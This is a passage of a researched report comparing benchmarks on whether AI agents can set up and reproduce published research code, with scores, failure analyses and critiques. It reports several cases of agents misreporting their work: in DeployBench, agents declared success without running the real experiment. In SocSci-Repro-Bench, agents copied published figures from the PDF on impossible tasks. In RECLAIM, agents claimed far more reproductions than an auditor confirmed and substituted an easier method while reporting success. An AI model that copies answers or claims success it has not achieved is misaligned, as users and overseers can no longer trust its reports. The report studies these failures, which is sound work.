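Nadgir and colleagues sorted 56 failures by cause and found that the causes differed by scaffold. In OpenCode, an open-source scaffold, 14 of the 20 failures were unresolved dependencies or timeouts after a series of failed fixes. In CORE-Agent, 14 of the 26 failures came from calculating or reporting the wrong quantity. Opus 4.5 scored 82% in both scaffolds, but the two runs had different outcomes on 12 of the 39 tasks. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 each solved every task in at least one scaffold, so no paper was too hard for either model.

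When code was broken, agents passed more often if they repaired it than if they replaced it. Agents passed 95.2% of the 269 runs in which they found the cause of the problem and made a targeted fix, compared with 67.8% of the 59 runs in which they abandoned the original code and wrote their own. In this report's terms, the agents in those 59 runs had switched from reproduction to reimplementation.

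The R code for one paper, on how cancer cells respond to drugs, needed a package that conflicted with the installed versions of other software. In OpenCode, GPT-5.4 noticed that the code used only one small part of the package, wrote a substitute for that part, and ran the paper's full analysis successfully. In CORE-Agent, Opus 4.5 could not load a different component, so it wrote a simplified calculation that left out the preprocessing and gave the wrong number.

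Some of the difference probably reflects harder problems, since agents may turn to rewriting only after other fixes have failed. Differences in difficulty between papers can't fully explain it, because the success rates were almost unchanged on the 26 papers where agents tried both approaches, at 96% for targeted fixes and 68% for rewriting. Codex CLI made targeted fixes in 82% of its runs and CORE-Agent in 49%, which may explain part of the difference in their scores.

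The agents were bad at judging whether they had succeeded. In repeated runs with five models in Codex CLI, they passed 93% of the time but reported an average confidence of 32%. Their confidence fell as more commands failed, although the number of failed commands was unrelated to success. The agents seem to have treated failed commands, which are a normal part of setup, as bad signs.

### Whole tasks and single steps in SUPER

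CORE-Bench tests setup indirectly, by requiring a number at the end, while other benchmarks test it more directly. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington built one of these, *SUPER* (2024), from the code of little-known machine learning papers. Half of its repositories had 14 or fewer GitHub stars, whereas the comparable benchmarks the team examined used repositories with thousands. Little-known code is often poorly documented and unmaintained.

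The main set has 45 tasks. Each requires the agent to install the software, adjust the code, run an experiment and report the results. Many tasks go beyond reproduction by asking the agent to run the experiment on a different data set or model. The team hired experts to solve every task and record their solutions step by step.

SUPER also makes 152 smaller problems from these solutions. Each problem leaves out the steps that dealt with a single difficulty, such as a library conflict. The other steps that do not depend on it have already been run, so the agent starts from the resulting state and has to do only the missing part. SUPER therefore has both end-to-end and conditional scores for the same repositories.

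The best agent in 2024, GPT-4o in the SWE-Agent scaffold, scored 16.3% on the whole tasks and 46.1% on the smaller problems. Each task yielded an average of 3.4 smaller problems. An agent with a 46.1% chance at each would solve that many in a row about 7% of the time, which is less than half the measured 16.3%. One likely reason for the gap is that some repositories are easier than others at every step, as with the tidy and untidy papers earlier. The comparison is rough, however, because SUPER gives partial credit when an agent gets some of the requested values right.

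On the smaller problems, agents did best at making code run without a graphics processor (73%) and at fixing specific errors (61%), followed by resolving dependencies (54%). They were worse at running the final experiment and reporting its results (43%), configuring it (38%) and preparing the data (27%). SUPER attributes this difference to error messages, which show the agent what to fix. But to load a new data set, an agent has to read the code and understand its structure, and agents often skipped this and invented settings that did not exist.

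This is compatible with CORE-Bench, where dependencies were the main obstacle for the same model, because the dependency problems in SUPER are smaller. A SUPER agent with a dependency problem has to resolve one conflict in an environment that otherwise works, while an agent at CORE-Bench's Hard level has to build the whole environment. SUPER also excluded solutions that required a different version of Python, which would have ruled out some of the worst conflicts.

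### Is setup still hard elsewhere?

Several other tests cover ordinary software as well as research code. *EnvBench* (2025) has 329 repositories in Python and 665 in Java and related languages. As of early 2025, its best method configured 6.69% of the Python repositories and 29.47% of the others. Some of the failures may not be the agents' fault, since the EnvBench team had not yet checked the repositories by hand.

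Scores have risen considerably on SetupBench, another collection of setup tasks. *HerAgent* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier results of 46.3% for GPT-4.1 and 57.4% for Claude 4 Sonnet, both in the general-purpose scaffold OpenHands. The paper's own scaffold, also called HerAgent, reached 90.7% with GPT-5.4 on 54 SetupBench repositories, counting a repository as a success if any of three attempts worked. The success rates of the three separate rounds were 68.5%, 75.9% and 74.1%, which are better estimates of what a user would get from one attempt.

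HerAgent is designed to handle a common setup problem in which a mistake may not cause an error until much later. In one example, an agent installs version 17 of Node, a program for running JavaScript. The installation succeeds, but several steps later the project fails to start because it needs an older version. HerAgent divides the work into blocks, such as installing a language or a project's libraries, and saves a copy of the environment after each block passes a check. When something breaks, it can return to the copy made before the mistake. At the end, it repeats the whole procedure in a clean container.

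Li and colleagues varied these features while keeping GPT-5.4 as the model. When the agent had to regenerate the entire setup script after each failure, success fell from 90.7% to 46.3%. When it repaired problems in the running environment but did not record the repairs in the script, success fell to 25.9%, because the script no longer worked on a clean machine. An agent can therefore get a study's code running without producing a setup script that works for other researchers.

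*DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on research code. Its 51 tasks use papers from 2008 to 2025 in machine learning, computer systems and scientific computing. The agent gets the paper, its code and a new virtual machine without even GPU drivers, and it may not use Docker. When the agent finishes, a hidden script runs a short version of one of the paper's experiments and checks the output.

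GPT-5.3-Codex came first with 51.0%, followed by DeepSeek-V4-Pro with 47.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 27.5%. GPT-5.3-Codex had passed 97.4% of the tasks in CORE-Bench v1.1. Part of this difference may come from the scaffold, because Wang and colleagues ran every model in OpenHands, while the CORE-Bench result used Codex CLI. They also allowed only 10 to 60 minutes per task.

The tasks are also harder. Five of them require the agent to build a modified Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and the five models passed these 24% of the time on average. Ten others use code from 2011 to 2018 that nobody has updated since 2020. To run one data storage system from 2011, GPT-5.3-Codex had to write a 52-line file that translated between an old library and its modern replacement, and edit eight other files. GPT-5.4 Mini tried simple substitutions on the same task and gave up.

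CORE-Bench also differs in giving the agent a question to answer. If the code does not run, the agent has no number to report and knows that it has more to do. In DeployBench, the agent has to judge when the environment is ready, and agents often got this wrong. They stopped on their own in 102 of the 181 failed runs, and in 60 of those they reported success. In one case, GPT-5.3-Codex tested the paper's library on a toy example and declared the job finished. The hidden script then failed to run the paper's real experiment because a standard package was missing. The agent could surely have installed that package if it had tried the experiment itself. Some of the gap between 97.4% and 51.0% therefore reflects poor checking rather than an inability to install software.

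*ResearchEnvBench* (2026), a similar test on AI research code, found that most failures came from incompletely installed dependencies and from packages that required particular versions of one another. Setup was therefore still an obstacle for agents in early 2026 when the code was older or needed special hardware. Newer models would probably do better.

Even these harder tests leave out the worst cases. Wang and colleagues excluded artifacts that they could not get working or that had missing data or model weights, and SUPER's main tasks all have an expert's working solution. The SUPER team also had GPT-4o write 604 extra tasks from the README files of other repositories, without asking experts to solve them. They checked a sample of 100 and found 19 that were not feasible, usually because of flawed instructions, missing code, or links to data that were dead or required permission.

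## SocSci-Repro-Bench and REPRO-Bench: screened and unscreened replication packages

When an agent fails to reproduce a result, either the agent or the replication package may be at fault. Alizadeh and colleagues built SocSci-Repro-Bench almost entirely from results they had already reproduced by hand, so that wrong answers could be attributed to the agent. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *REPRO-BENCH*, instead included papers with known errors and had agents rate how reproducible each paper is. Both social science benchmarks supply the original authors' code, which Kohler and colleagues withhold in their test.

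### Results that came out the same three times

Alizadeh and colleagues searched an academic database for 13 topics, such as misinformation, inequality and hate speech, and took the 25 most relevant papers on each. They favored general science journals such as *Nature* and *Science*, partly because these often require authors to share data and code. They dropped papers without usable materials in R, Python or Stata, and papers whose code produced fewer than two figures or tables from the main text. This left 54 papers in political science, sociology, psychology and communication.

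They then ran each paper's code three times and kept only the results that matched the published ones every time. In a study of cheating on online surveys, one coefficient came out as 0.43, 0.40 and 0.41, so they left it out. They wrote two to seven tasks for each paper, 221 in all. Most require reporting a number or interpreting a plot, such as identifying which measure has the highest coefficient.

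Ten of the tasks are impossible because the necessary data are not available. The survey study released its German data but not its American data. One task is to find the share of German respondents who cheated, which is 0.236. Another is to find the same share for the Americans, and the correct answer is "No Data". These tasks test whether an agent recognizes when it can't reproduce a result.

The agent receives the data and code, so it does no retrieval. A task file also lists the main scripts to run and the ones to skip. Research assistants removed titles, authors' names and stored results from the folders, so the agent can't use the shortcut that Nadgir and colleagues found in many CORE-Bench tasks.

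SocSci-Repro-Bench leaves the code otherwise unchanged, so the agent still has to install packages, correct file paths, and deal with libraries that are missing or have changed. It may install software but can't search the web, so it can't look up an error message or find the published paper. The screening guarantees that someone can get the code to run, but not that it runs without further setup.

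### What separated the two agents

Alizadeh and colleagues ran both agents on the whole benchmark three times and averaged the results. An "execution failure" is a task on which the agent encountered an error or missing requirement it could not resolve.

| | Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks correct | 93.4% | 62.1% |
| Papers with every task correct | 78.0% | 35.8% |
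| Execution failures | 0% | 17.8% |
| Tasks correct, excluding execution failures | 93.4% | 75.5% |

Most of the obstacles that stopped Codex were ordinary setup problems. One script used a function that a newer version of a Python library had removed. Other scripts worked only inside RStudio, a program for editing R code, or pointed to folders such as "C:/Users/". Three papers needed Stata, which Codex could not find on the machine. Claude Code had the same folders and produced an answer for every task.

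Another test suggests that Codex understood the studies almost as well as Claude Code did. Alizadeh and colleagues had both agents infer each paper's research questions from its code and data, which didn't require running the code. Claude Code matched 73.5% of the questions and Codex 70.0%, a gap of 3.5 points, compared with 31 points on the main tasks.

Codex's errors also clustered in particular papers: it got every task right on 35.8% of them. With about four tasks per paper and an accuracy of 62.1%, that share would have been only about 15% if its errors had fallen at random. The clustering is consistent with broken packages each causing several wrong answers, but it could also mean that some analyses are harder than others.

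Execution failures account for about 13 of the 31 points between Codex and Claude Code. If Codex had got every task running and been as accurate as it was on the tasks it did run, it would have scored 75.5%, still 18 points below Claude Code. The remaining 18 points come from tasks on which Codex gave a wrong answer.

Some of those wrong answers may still come from setup problems, because the two agents had different prompts. Alizadeh and colleagues instructed Claude Code to leave the original code alone unless a change was strictly necessary. Codex scored only 47.2% with that prompt, and they then gave it extra guidance on paths and dependencies, which raised its score by 15 points. But they also instructed Codex to write a new script for each paper and to convert Stata code into R. A converted script can run without errors and still give a slightly different number. In CORE-Bench, too,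 agents passed less often when they replaced code than when they repaired it.

The gap is probably not a fixed difference in ability either. GPT-5.3-Codex passed nearly every task in CORE-Bench v1.1, so it can handle setup well under other conditions. The screening may also have missed some incomplete packages. The list of Codex's failures includes two papers with missing data files and one with no script to run. If those files really were missing, the agent was not at fault for those failures.

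Alizadeh and colleagues changed the model, the scaffold and the prompt together, so their comparison can't show which mattered most. In *Automating Computational Reproducibility in Social Science*, Shah, Hopfgartner and Bleier (2026) isolated the scaffold by using one model, Qwen3-Coder, in both Claude Code and OpenCode. They made 130 test cases by damaging copies of the code from five R studies that had reproduced fully. The mildest cases had wrong paths, missing packages or typos. The middle group added problems such as outdated packages and missing variables, and the worst cases lacked whole functions or blocks of analysis. A repair counted only if the output matched the original.

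Claude Code repaired 96.3% of the mildest cases, 91.7% of the middle group and 82.1% of the worst. OpenCode repaired 81.5%, 76.9% and 69.2%. The scaffold alone made a difference of 13 to 15 points. Letting the model work on the files itself made an even larger difference. When Shah and colleagues instead sent the model the script, the error messages and the paper, and ran whatever code it returned, it repaired about 54% of cases at every level of damage. All the cases come from five studies, so the exact percentages may not hold for other papers.

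### What happened when the agents could read the paper

In the main test, the agents did not have the paper. Alizadeh and colleagues repeated the test with the paper's PDF in the folder, and then again with a prompt that encouraged agents to match the published results.

| What the agent received | Claude Code, all tasks | Claude Code, impossible tasks | Codex, all tasks | Codex, impossible tasks |
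|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and data | 93.4% | 100% | 62.1% | 100% |
| Code, data and paper | 94.5% | 63.3% | 65.4% | 90.0% |
| Code, data, paper and a prompt to match it | 94.1% | 70.0% | 74.1% | 60.0% |

Giving agents the paper raised overall accuracy slightly. Some of this help was probably legitimate, since a paper can show which analysis comes first or what a variable means. Codex's execution failures fell from 17.8% to 12.2% of tasks.

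Agents did worse on the impossible tasks when they had the published paper. Each agent attempted ten such tasks three times. Claude Code gave a wrong answer in 11 of its 30 attempts, for an accuracy of 63.3%, and Codex did so in 3. In the survey study, the data behind the American figure are missing, but the published paper still reports the figure. An agent that can't calculate a number can therefore copy it from the PDF, and Alizadeh and colleagues found that the agents tended to do this. With only ten tasks, it is hard to say whether Claude Code is more prone to copying than Codex.

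The agents may also have copied on the other 211 tasks, but the benchmark can't detect copying there. For those tasks, Alizadeh and colleagues kept only results that matched the published ones, so a copied number is always correct. With the impossible tasks excluded, Claude Code's accuracy rose from about 93% to 96% when it had the paper, but the scores don't show how much of that rise came from better reproduction. The impossible tasks make up less than 5% of the benchmark, so failures on them barely change the overall score.

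The third row of the table covers a test of whether agents under pressure to confirm a paper will alter the analysis to match it. For example, if the authors' code gives an effect of 0.12 and the paper reports 0.18, an agent might drop control variables or exclude some participants until it gets 0.18. Alizadeh and colleagues created this pressure by telling the agents to try other "analytically defensible approaches" and choose the results closest to the paper's.

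Under this prompt, Codex's accuracy on the impossible tasks fell from 90.0% to 60.0%. Claude Code scored 70.0%, which Alizadeh and colleagues compare with the 100% it scored without the paper. But the agents had the paper in these runs, so the fairer comparison is with the 63.3% Claude Code scored with the paper and without this prompt. The prompt therefore did not lower Claude Code's accuracy, and only Codex's result is evidence that framing matters.

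Under the same prompt, Codex's execution failures fell to 0.5% of tasks and its overall accuracy rose to 74.1%. Alizadeh and colleagues suggest that the pressure made Codex persist through errors. Codex may also have filled gaps with numbers from the paper, which would also lower the failure rate and raise the score. The experiment provides little evidence about whether agents would search for a convenient analysis, because the original code already gives the published result on the 211 possible tasks.

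### Could the agents have remembered the results?

An agent might also recall a published result from its training data. Alizadeh and colleagues looked for signs of this by asking the agents to guess each paper's title, authors, journal and year from the anonymized folder. Claude Code got all four right for 6 of the 54 papers (11.1%). Codex did so for none and usually answered that it did not know. Neither agent could have recalled results for most papers by first recognizing the paper, though a model might recall a finding without being able to name its source.

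They also compared papers published before and after each model's training cutoff. Claude Code scored 93.3% on the older papers and 96.2% on the newer ones, and Codex scored 62.9% and 62.5%. If the agents had relied on memory, they should have done worse on the newer papers.

Incorrect training cutoffs weaken this comparison. Alizadeh and colleagues assumed cutoffs of April 2025 for Claude Code and May 2024 for Codex. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives August 2025 for Opus 4.6, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex* gives August 31, 2025 for that model. Only six of the 54 papers came out later than that. For Codex, 17 of the 23 papers in the "after" group appeared before the actual cutoff, so its two scores don't separate old papers from new ones. The problem is smaller for Claude Code, since six of its eight "after" papers were new, but six papers is a small sample.

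Alizadeh and colleagues also ran both agents on the 28 social science papers in CORE-Bench. With titles and authors' names visible, both agents got every task right. After the researchers removed this information, Claude Code scored 88.9% and Codex 76.5%. They conclude that the agents had been retrieving or inferring some answers from the papers' identities. The researchers may also have deleted stored results, as they did for their own benchmark, and the scores may have fallen because the agents could no longer read the answers from a file. Either way, the perfect scores overstated how much the agents were reproducing.

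### Rating a paper instead of recovering a number

REPRO-Bench has 112 papers, each with a public replication package and a published report by people who checked it. Ninety-two come from the 110 papers that the Institute for Replication's network reproduced. Hu and colleagues added 20 with known problems, found through the institute's later reports, a database of retracted papers, and posts on Twitter. The packages contain 142 files on average, and many use Stata. Every paper has available materials and code that runs in less than two hours, so the papers are not a random sample of social science. But Hu and colleagues did not require the results from a package to match its paper.

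The agent receives the replication package, the paper and a list of its major findings, on a machine with Stata and other software already installed. It must then rate the paper from 1 to 4.

| Rating | Meaning | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The major findings can't be reproduced | 20 |
| 2 | The code has minor errors or inconsistencies | 36 |
| 3 | The paper has minor reporting problems, such as rounding errors | 8 |
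| 4 | The major findings are fully reproducible | 48 |

An agent can recover every number in a paper and still give the wrong rating. In one paper rated 2, on attitudes to a treaty banning nuclear weapons, the code handles missing gender values inconsistently. The findings still hold, so an agent that only compares numbers would rate the paper 4. In a paper rated 3, the authors reported a value of 3.848 as 3.9, apparently because they rounded it to 3.85 and then to 3.9. To give the right rating, an agent has to notice the mistake and judge how much it matters.

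The same difference would arise if the bus study had some towns in the wrong group. On SocSci-Repro-Bench, the published 1.3 would still be the correct answer. On REPRO-Bench, the correct rating would depend on whether the finding holds once the grouping is fixed.

A correct rating, however, doesn't prove that the agent reproduced anything. Someone who rated every paper 4 without opening a file would be right 42.9% of the time. None of the agents that Hu and colleagues tested in 2025, all of which used GPT-4o, did as well. CORE-Agent scored 21.4%, and REPRO-Agent, Hu and colleagues' improved version of it, scored 36.6%.

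Setup problems are especially harmful on this benchmark because an agent that can't run the code may blame the paper. Hu and colleagues examined cases where agents gave a 1 to papers that deserved a 4. The most common cause was that the agent failed to find a file. One package contained all the necessary data, but two files were not in the folder where the code ran. AutoGPT and CORE-Agent decided that the data were missing without searching the rest of the package. An agent that gave up this easily would get full marks on an impossible task in SocSci-Repro-Bench.

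### Accuracy by difficulty of execution

Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *PaperRepro*, tried to reduce such failures by dividing the work among three agents. The first sets up the environment and plans which scripts to run, the second runs them and saves the results, and the third compares those results with the paper and gives the rating. With GPT-4o, this system rated 44.6% of the REPRO-Bench papers correctly, which is better than REPRO-Agent but only two papers better than always answering 4.

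PaperRepro correctly gave 17 of the 20 papers whose findings can't be reproduced a rating of 1, meaning irreproducible. It also gave 32 of the other 92 papers a 1, so about two-thirds of its 1 ratings were wrong. Zhang and colleagues traced 14 of these 32 errors to setup problems, such as missing or incompatible libraries, and another 7 to running the wrong script or scripts in the wrong order. In two cases, the reference rating may have been wrong.

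They therefore checked all 112 papers and corrected 13, either by changing the rating or by removing findings that the package could not produce. They also sorted the papers by how hard the code is to run. Easy packages have documentation that explains how to produce each result, and a user has to edit at most two files, only to correct paths. Medium packages have fairly clear guidance, and a user has to edit at most four files. Hard packages have unclear instructions, need more edits, or produce so many outputs that they are difficult to match to tables.

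| Difficulty | Papers | Correct ratings | Correct if every rating were 4 | Papers deserving 2 to 4 that received 2 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 28 | 75.0% | 60.7% | 86.4% |
| Medium | 36 | 55.6% | 55.6% | 76.7% |
| Hard | 48 | 33.3% | 29.2% | 47.4% |

PaperRepro's accuracy falls by more than half from the easy packages to the hard ones, partly because of execution difficulty and partly because the mix of correct ratings differs. Half of the hard papers should be rated 2 or 3, compared with fewer than a fifth of the easy ones, and PaperRepro usually gets these papers wrong. On the original benchmark, it correctly rated only 14% of the 2s and 11% of the 3s.

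The last column is a better guide to the effect of setup. It shows the share of reproducible papers that PaperRepro did not call irreproducible, ignoring any confusion among the ratings 2, 3 and 4. This share also drops sharply, from 86.4% to 47.4%. It is still an indirect measure, since an agent that always answered 4 would score 100% without running any code.

Zhang and colleagues ran each experiment twice and counted a rating as wrong only if both runs were wrong, so a user who runs the system once should expect lower accuracy. GPT-4o is a 2024 model, and newer agents would probably run many more of the hard packages. But better setup alone would not make their ratings accurate, because an agent can run every script successfully and still overlook an error in the code.

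## RECLAIM: machine-learning papers sorted by what their authors released

The benchmarks in the last two sections all supply the authors' code. RECLAIM, which Salunkhe and colleagues published in September 2026, gives the agent whatever a paper's authors released, and for some papers that includes no code. Its 100 papers come from the 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and fall into three tiers based on what is missing.

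| Tier | What the authors released | What the agent has to do | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run | Code, data and trained weights | Run the code | 34 |
| Retrain | Code and data, but no weights | Train the model, then test it | 33 |
| Reimplement | No code, though the data are public | Write the method from the paper, then run it | 33 |

The first two tiers test reproduction and the last tests reimplementation.

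### How many papers release their code

To fill the tiers, Salunkhe and colleagues sampled 1,000 NeurIPS 2025 papers and had an AI agent look for each paper's artifacts. An artifact counted as available only if the agent could open it, so anything behind a paywall, a sign-up form or a permission request counted as missing. The agent fully verified 687 papers. Of these, 33% belonged in the Run tier, 44% in Retrain and 13% in Reimplement. Another 5% were blocked because they depended on data the public can't get, and 5% had no experiments to reproduce.

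So at least 77% of the verified papers had released code. SCORE's researchers obtained code for only 24% of the social science papers they examined, though those papers were much older.

However, released code is often incomplete. Iversen, Nasri and colleagues used a language model to audit 100 randomly chosen empirical papers from the same conference (*Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*). They could retrieve code for 87 of them, but the audit found the code behind every result it traced for only 8%. RECLAIM uses one result per paper, so a paper can be in the Run tier even if the code for its other results is missing.

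Salunkhe and colleagues drew a pool of 200 eligible papers, divided equally among the tiers, and checked the evidence on every artifact by hand. They dropped papers that needed paid AI services or had inaccessible artifacts. Because the first search could have missed some code, they also had a second model search the web for code from the papers that seemed to have none.

### One target for each paper

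Each paper has a single target, the result that takes the fewest resources to reproduce while still supporting the paper's main claim. One paper introduces SharpZO, a method for adapting a vision-language model to a new task. Its target is 79.42% accuracy on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, using the CLIP model and 16 labeled examples of each type of image. To succeed, an agent has to get that accuracy from an experiment it ran itself. If a paper states no tolerance, a result within 5% of the target is close enough, which for SharpZO would mean about 75.4% to 83.4%.

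The agent receives the paper, its supplement, the target value and links to the artifacts. Somebody has already checked the links, so the agent does almost no retrieval, but it still has to pick the right version of each artifact. For example, the repository for TabDPT, a model for tabular data, now loads newer weights than the paper used. An agent had to go back to an older release to reproduce the published numbers.

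The agent has to do almost all of the setup. It starts with Python and some compilers but not PyTorch, the library that most of this code needs. The test machines also have ARM processors, and many packages have no ready-made version for ARM, so the agent sometimes has to build them from source. It must also work out the settings that produced the target, because Salunkhe and colleagues withhold them.

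Each paper has a budget of 8, 32 or 96 hours on an Nvidia H100, a data-center GPU. SharpZO, which has an 8-hour budget, should need about four minutes.

### How the auditor grades a run

Claude Sonnet 5 grades every run from its logs, transcript and saved files. It treats the agent's report as unverified, traces each number to the command that produced it, and checks that the agent ran the right experiment. It can recalculate a score from the saved outputs but doesn't repeat the experiment. It gives each run a mark from 0 to 10, and a mark of 8 or more counts as a reproduction. An agent that reports a different quantity instead of the target gets 0.

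The agents' own verdicts would have been a poor substitute for the auditor's. The agents claimed 128 reproductions, and the auditor confirmed 73. The auditor confirmed 10 for MiniMax-M2.7, which had claimed 43, and 27 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which had claimed only 19.

Three people also graded the 396 runs that started, one person per run, without seeing the auditor's marks. The auditor's verdicts matched theirs with an F1 score of 0.82, where 1 would be perfect agreement on which runs were reproductions. If the human graders had also confirmed 73 runs, about 60 would be on both lists. That is reasonable agreement, but some tiers have only a few successes per agent, so a few disputed verdicts could noticeably change an agent's success rate.

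At least one verdict looks harsh. DeepSeek-V4-Flash tested the released weights of CQ-DINO, an object-detection model, and got 46.3%, exactly the target. The auditor gave the attempt 4 out of 10 because the withheld settings describe training the model for 24 rounds. But CQ-DINO is in the Run tier, where using the released weights is supposed to be enough, and the benchmark's estimate of 0.64 GPU-hours looks far too small for that training.

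In another case, the agent DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed but reproduced little of the improvement the paper reports. The paper proposes a change to language models called LayerNorm Scaling, which lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 26.73 to 25.76. The agent got 25.07 without the change and 24.93 with it, close enough to the target of 25.76 to pass. Its improvement was 0.14, compared with 0.97 in the paper. The auditor noted this as a minor deviation, since the agent had trained each version only once.

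### Scores by tier

Each of the four agents attempted each paper once.

| Agent | Run | Retrain | Reimplement | All papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 14 of 34 (41%) | 9 of 33 (27%) | 4 of 33 (12%) | 27% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 9 of 34 (26%) | 9 of 33 (27%) | 5 of 33 (15%) | 23% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 5 of 34 (15%) | 6 of 33 (18%) | 2 of 33 (6%) | 13% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3 of 34 (9%) | 5 of 33 (15%) | 2 of 33 (6%) | 10% |
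| All four | 23% | 22% | 10% | 18% |

Every agent did worst on the Reimplement tier. Only DeepSeek-V4-Flash did worse at each step from Run to Retrain to Reimplement, and Salunkhe and colleagues tested whether these drops could be due to chance. The gap between its Run and Reimplement scores is statistically significant (z = 2.7), but the gap between Run and Retrain is not (z = 1.2). By the same test, the gap between Muse Spark 1.2's Run and Reimplement scores is not significant either (z = 1.1). Muse Spark 1.2 beat DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the Reimplement tier by one paper.

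Missing weights seem to have made little difference, perhaps because the Run and Retrain tiers don't reliably separate papers that need training from papers that don't. SharpZO is in the Run tier because CLIP's weights are public, but the agent still has to carry out SharpZO's tuning. LayerNorm Scaling is also in the Run tier, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash spent about three GPU-hours training a language model for it. Several Retrain papers have targets that need almost no GPU time.

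### How the runs failed

Salunkhe and colleagues used a language model to classify each transcript by the main reason for the run's outcome. The breakdown below groups the runs by whether each paper's authors released code.

| Outcome | Code released (268 runs) | No code released (132 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduced the target | 22% | 10% |
| Ran the right experiment but missed the target | 23% | 11% |
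| Rewrote the method without checking it | 9% | 29% |
| Ran a different experiment | 8% | 18% |
| Used the wrong weights, data or scale | 10% | 8% |
| Never started the experiment | 1% | 8% |
| Reported a number found in the repository | 3% | 0% |
| Installation failure, no result or no label | 23% | 16% |

When there was no code, agents most often failed by writing their own version and never testing it against the paper. On one image-classification paper, MiniMax-M2.7 implemented the paper's baseline method and got 54.21% instead of the reported 61.4%. The gap was a clear sign of a mistake in its code, but the agent carried on and ended at 40.82% against a target of 65.9%.

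Agents also swapped a difficult method for an easier one. Muse Spark 1.2 implemented its interpretation of one paper's training rule, and accuracy stayed near 12%. It then switched to a standard training method, reached 89.26%, and reported beating the 79.01% target. The auditor gave it 0 because it had not tested the paper's method.

The two tiers with code differed in smaller ways. Agents ran the right experiment but missed the target in 37 of the 132 Retrain runs, compared with 24 of the 136 Run-tier runs. They measured the wrong weights or data in 18 Run-tier runs, compared with 9 Retrain runs. For seven papers, a setting in the released files differed from the one in the paper.

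Installation problems were the main cause of failure in only 24 of the 400 runs (6%). MiniMax-M2.7 accounted for 11 of those and DeepSeek-V4-Flash for one. This is surprising, since the agents had unusual processors and no prepared environment. It suggests that even agents well short of the best available can now install most research code, and fail at a later stage.

Some of the remaining setup problems caused no error message. Installing the code for Toto, a forecasting model, replaced PyTorch with a version that couldn't use the GPU, and Muse Spark 1.2 noticed only because it checked. In another repository, the training script ignored a setting that the paper relies on and used a default of 0.5 instead of 0.9. Muse Spark 1.2 found this by reading the code, fixed it and got 98.90 against a target of 98.89.

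### Unspent budgets and cost

Failed runs used an average of 29% of their GPU budgets, so most agents did not stop for lack of computing time. The figure overstates how readily they gave up, because the budgets were generous. Salunkhe and colleagues estimate that the computing time the papers required would have used about 45% of an agent's total budget.

The agents seem to have stopped early on the 12 papers with 96-hour budgets. Reproducing these papers should have taken about 56% of the available time, but the agents used 6.2% and succeeded in 1 of 48 runs. Salunkhe and colleagues suspect that papers needing more computing are also more complicated to reproduce.

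The 396 runs cost $4,835, or $12.21 per run and $66 per confirmed reproduction. GPU time made up 78% of the cost. MiniMax-M2.7 was the cheapest agent to run, at $6.17 per paper, but it failed so often that each of its reproductions cost about $61, compared with $50 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. These figures exclude the cost of grading, and without grading a user would not know which claimed reproductions to believe.

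### Is missing code the reason?

Salunkhe and colleagues interpret DeepSeek-V4-Flash's fall from 41% to 12% as showing that the model does far better when it can run the authors' code. That is plausible, but the Run and Reimplement tiers contain different papers and differ in more than the availability of code.

The tiers differ in how much computing they require. The average target needs an estimated 4 GPU-hours in the Run tier, 12 in Retrain and 19 in Reimplement. Eight Reimplement papers have a 96-hour budget, and no Run papers do. Agents did worse on papers with larger budgets. If every paper had received the average mark for its budget size, the Run tier would have averaged 4.5 out of 10 and the Reimplement tier 3.9. The actual averages were 4.4 and 3.5, so budget size alone could account for up to two-thirds of the gap. The true share is probably lower, because most of the papers with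 the largest budgets also lack code, which would have lowered their marks anyway.

Retrain and Reimplement make a better comparison. Each tier has 16 papers with the smallest budget, and the average mark predicted from budget sizes is almost the same for both. The four agents together reproduced 29 targets at Retrain and 13 at Reimplement, from 132 runs per tier. This is the best evidence in RECLAIM that missing code matters, but it isn't conclusive, because DeepSeek-V4-Flash's own scores of 9 and 4 could differ by chance.

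The papers may differ in other ways too. Researchers who don't release code might describe their methods less fully, or work on problems where code is harder to share. The agents may also have seen some of the released code in training, which would raise their scores only in the tiers that have it. A cleaner test would use papers with released code and withhold it from the agents. PaperBench withholds all of it, and AutoExperiment withholds part.

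Nobody tried to replicate the papers by hand, so it's also hard to say how many of the failures the agents caused. In 76 runs, the agent ran the right experiment and still missed the target. It may have made a subtle mistake, but the cause could also be random variation, different hardware or an error in the paper.

The scores are also weak evidence of what the best agents of late 2026 can do. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of their cost, and ran the other models in a deliberately simple scaffold. On CORE-Bench, a better scaffold raised one model's score by 36 points, so 41% is unlikely to be close to the limit for the Run tier.

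### What the scores imply for the whole conference

RECLAIM gives each tier about a third of its papers, but only 13% of the verified NeurIPS papers belonged in the Reimplement tier. Weighting DeepSeek-V4-Flash's scores by each tier's real share gives a better estimate of how it would do on a typical paper. The three shares add up to 90%, so the calculation is:

(33 × 0.412 + 44 × 0.273 + 13 × 0.121) / 90 ≈ 0.30

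This estimate is only slightly higher than DeepSeek-V4-Flash's 27% on the benchmark. The conference has a smaller share of Reimplement papers, which raises the estimate, but most of the difference is made up by Retrain papers, where the model scored close to its overall average. With one run per paper, the estimate has a margin of error of about 10 points either way.

The 30% score excludes the 5% of papers whose data the public can't get. Counting those as failures changes the denominator from 90 to 95 and gives 29%. Salunkhe and colleagues also dropped 15 papers from their pool of 200 because the papers needed paid AI services. Counting a similar share of the conference's papers as failures would lower the rate to roughly 26%.

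These corrections are small compared with the one for SCORE, where counting all the papers with missing materials cut the human success rate from 72% to 17.5%. Machine learning researchers often use public data sets, so unavailable data prevents replication of far fewer of their papers. But even the 26% is correct only if an agent could find every artifact without the checked links. It also doesn't cover the 313 sampled papers that the classifier could not fully verify.

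### The ICML 2026 Open Reproductions challenge

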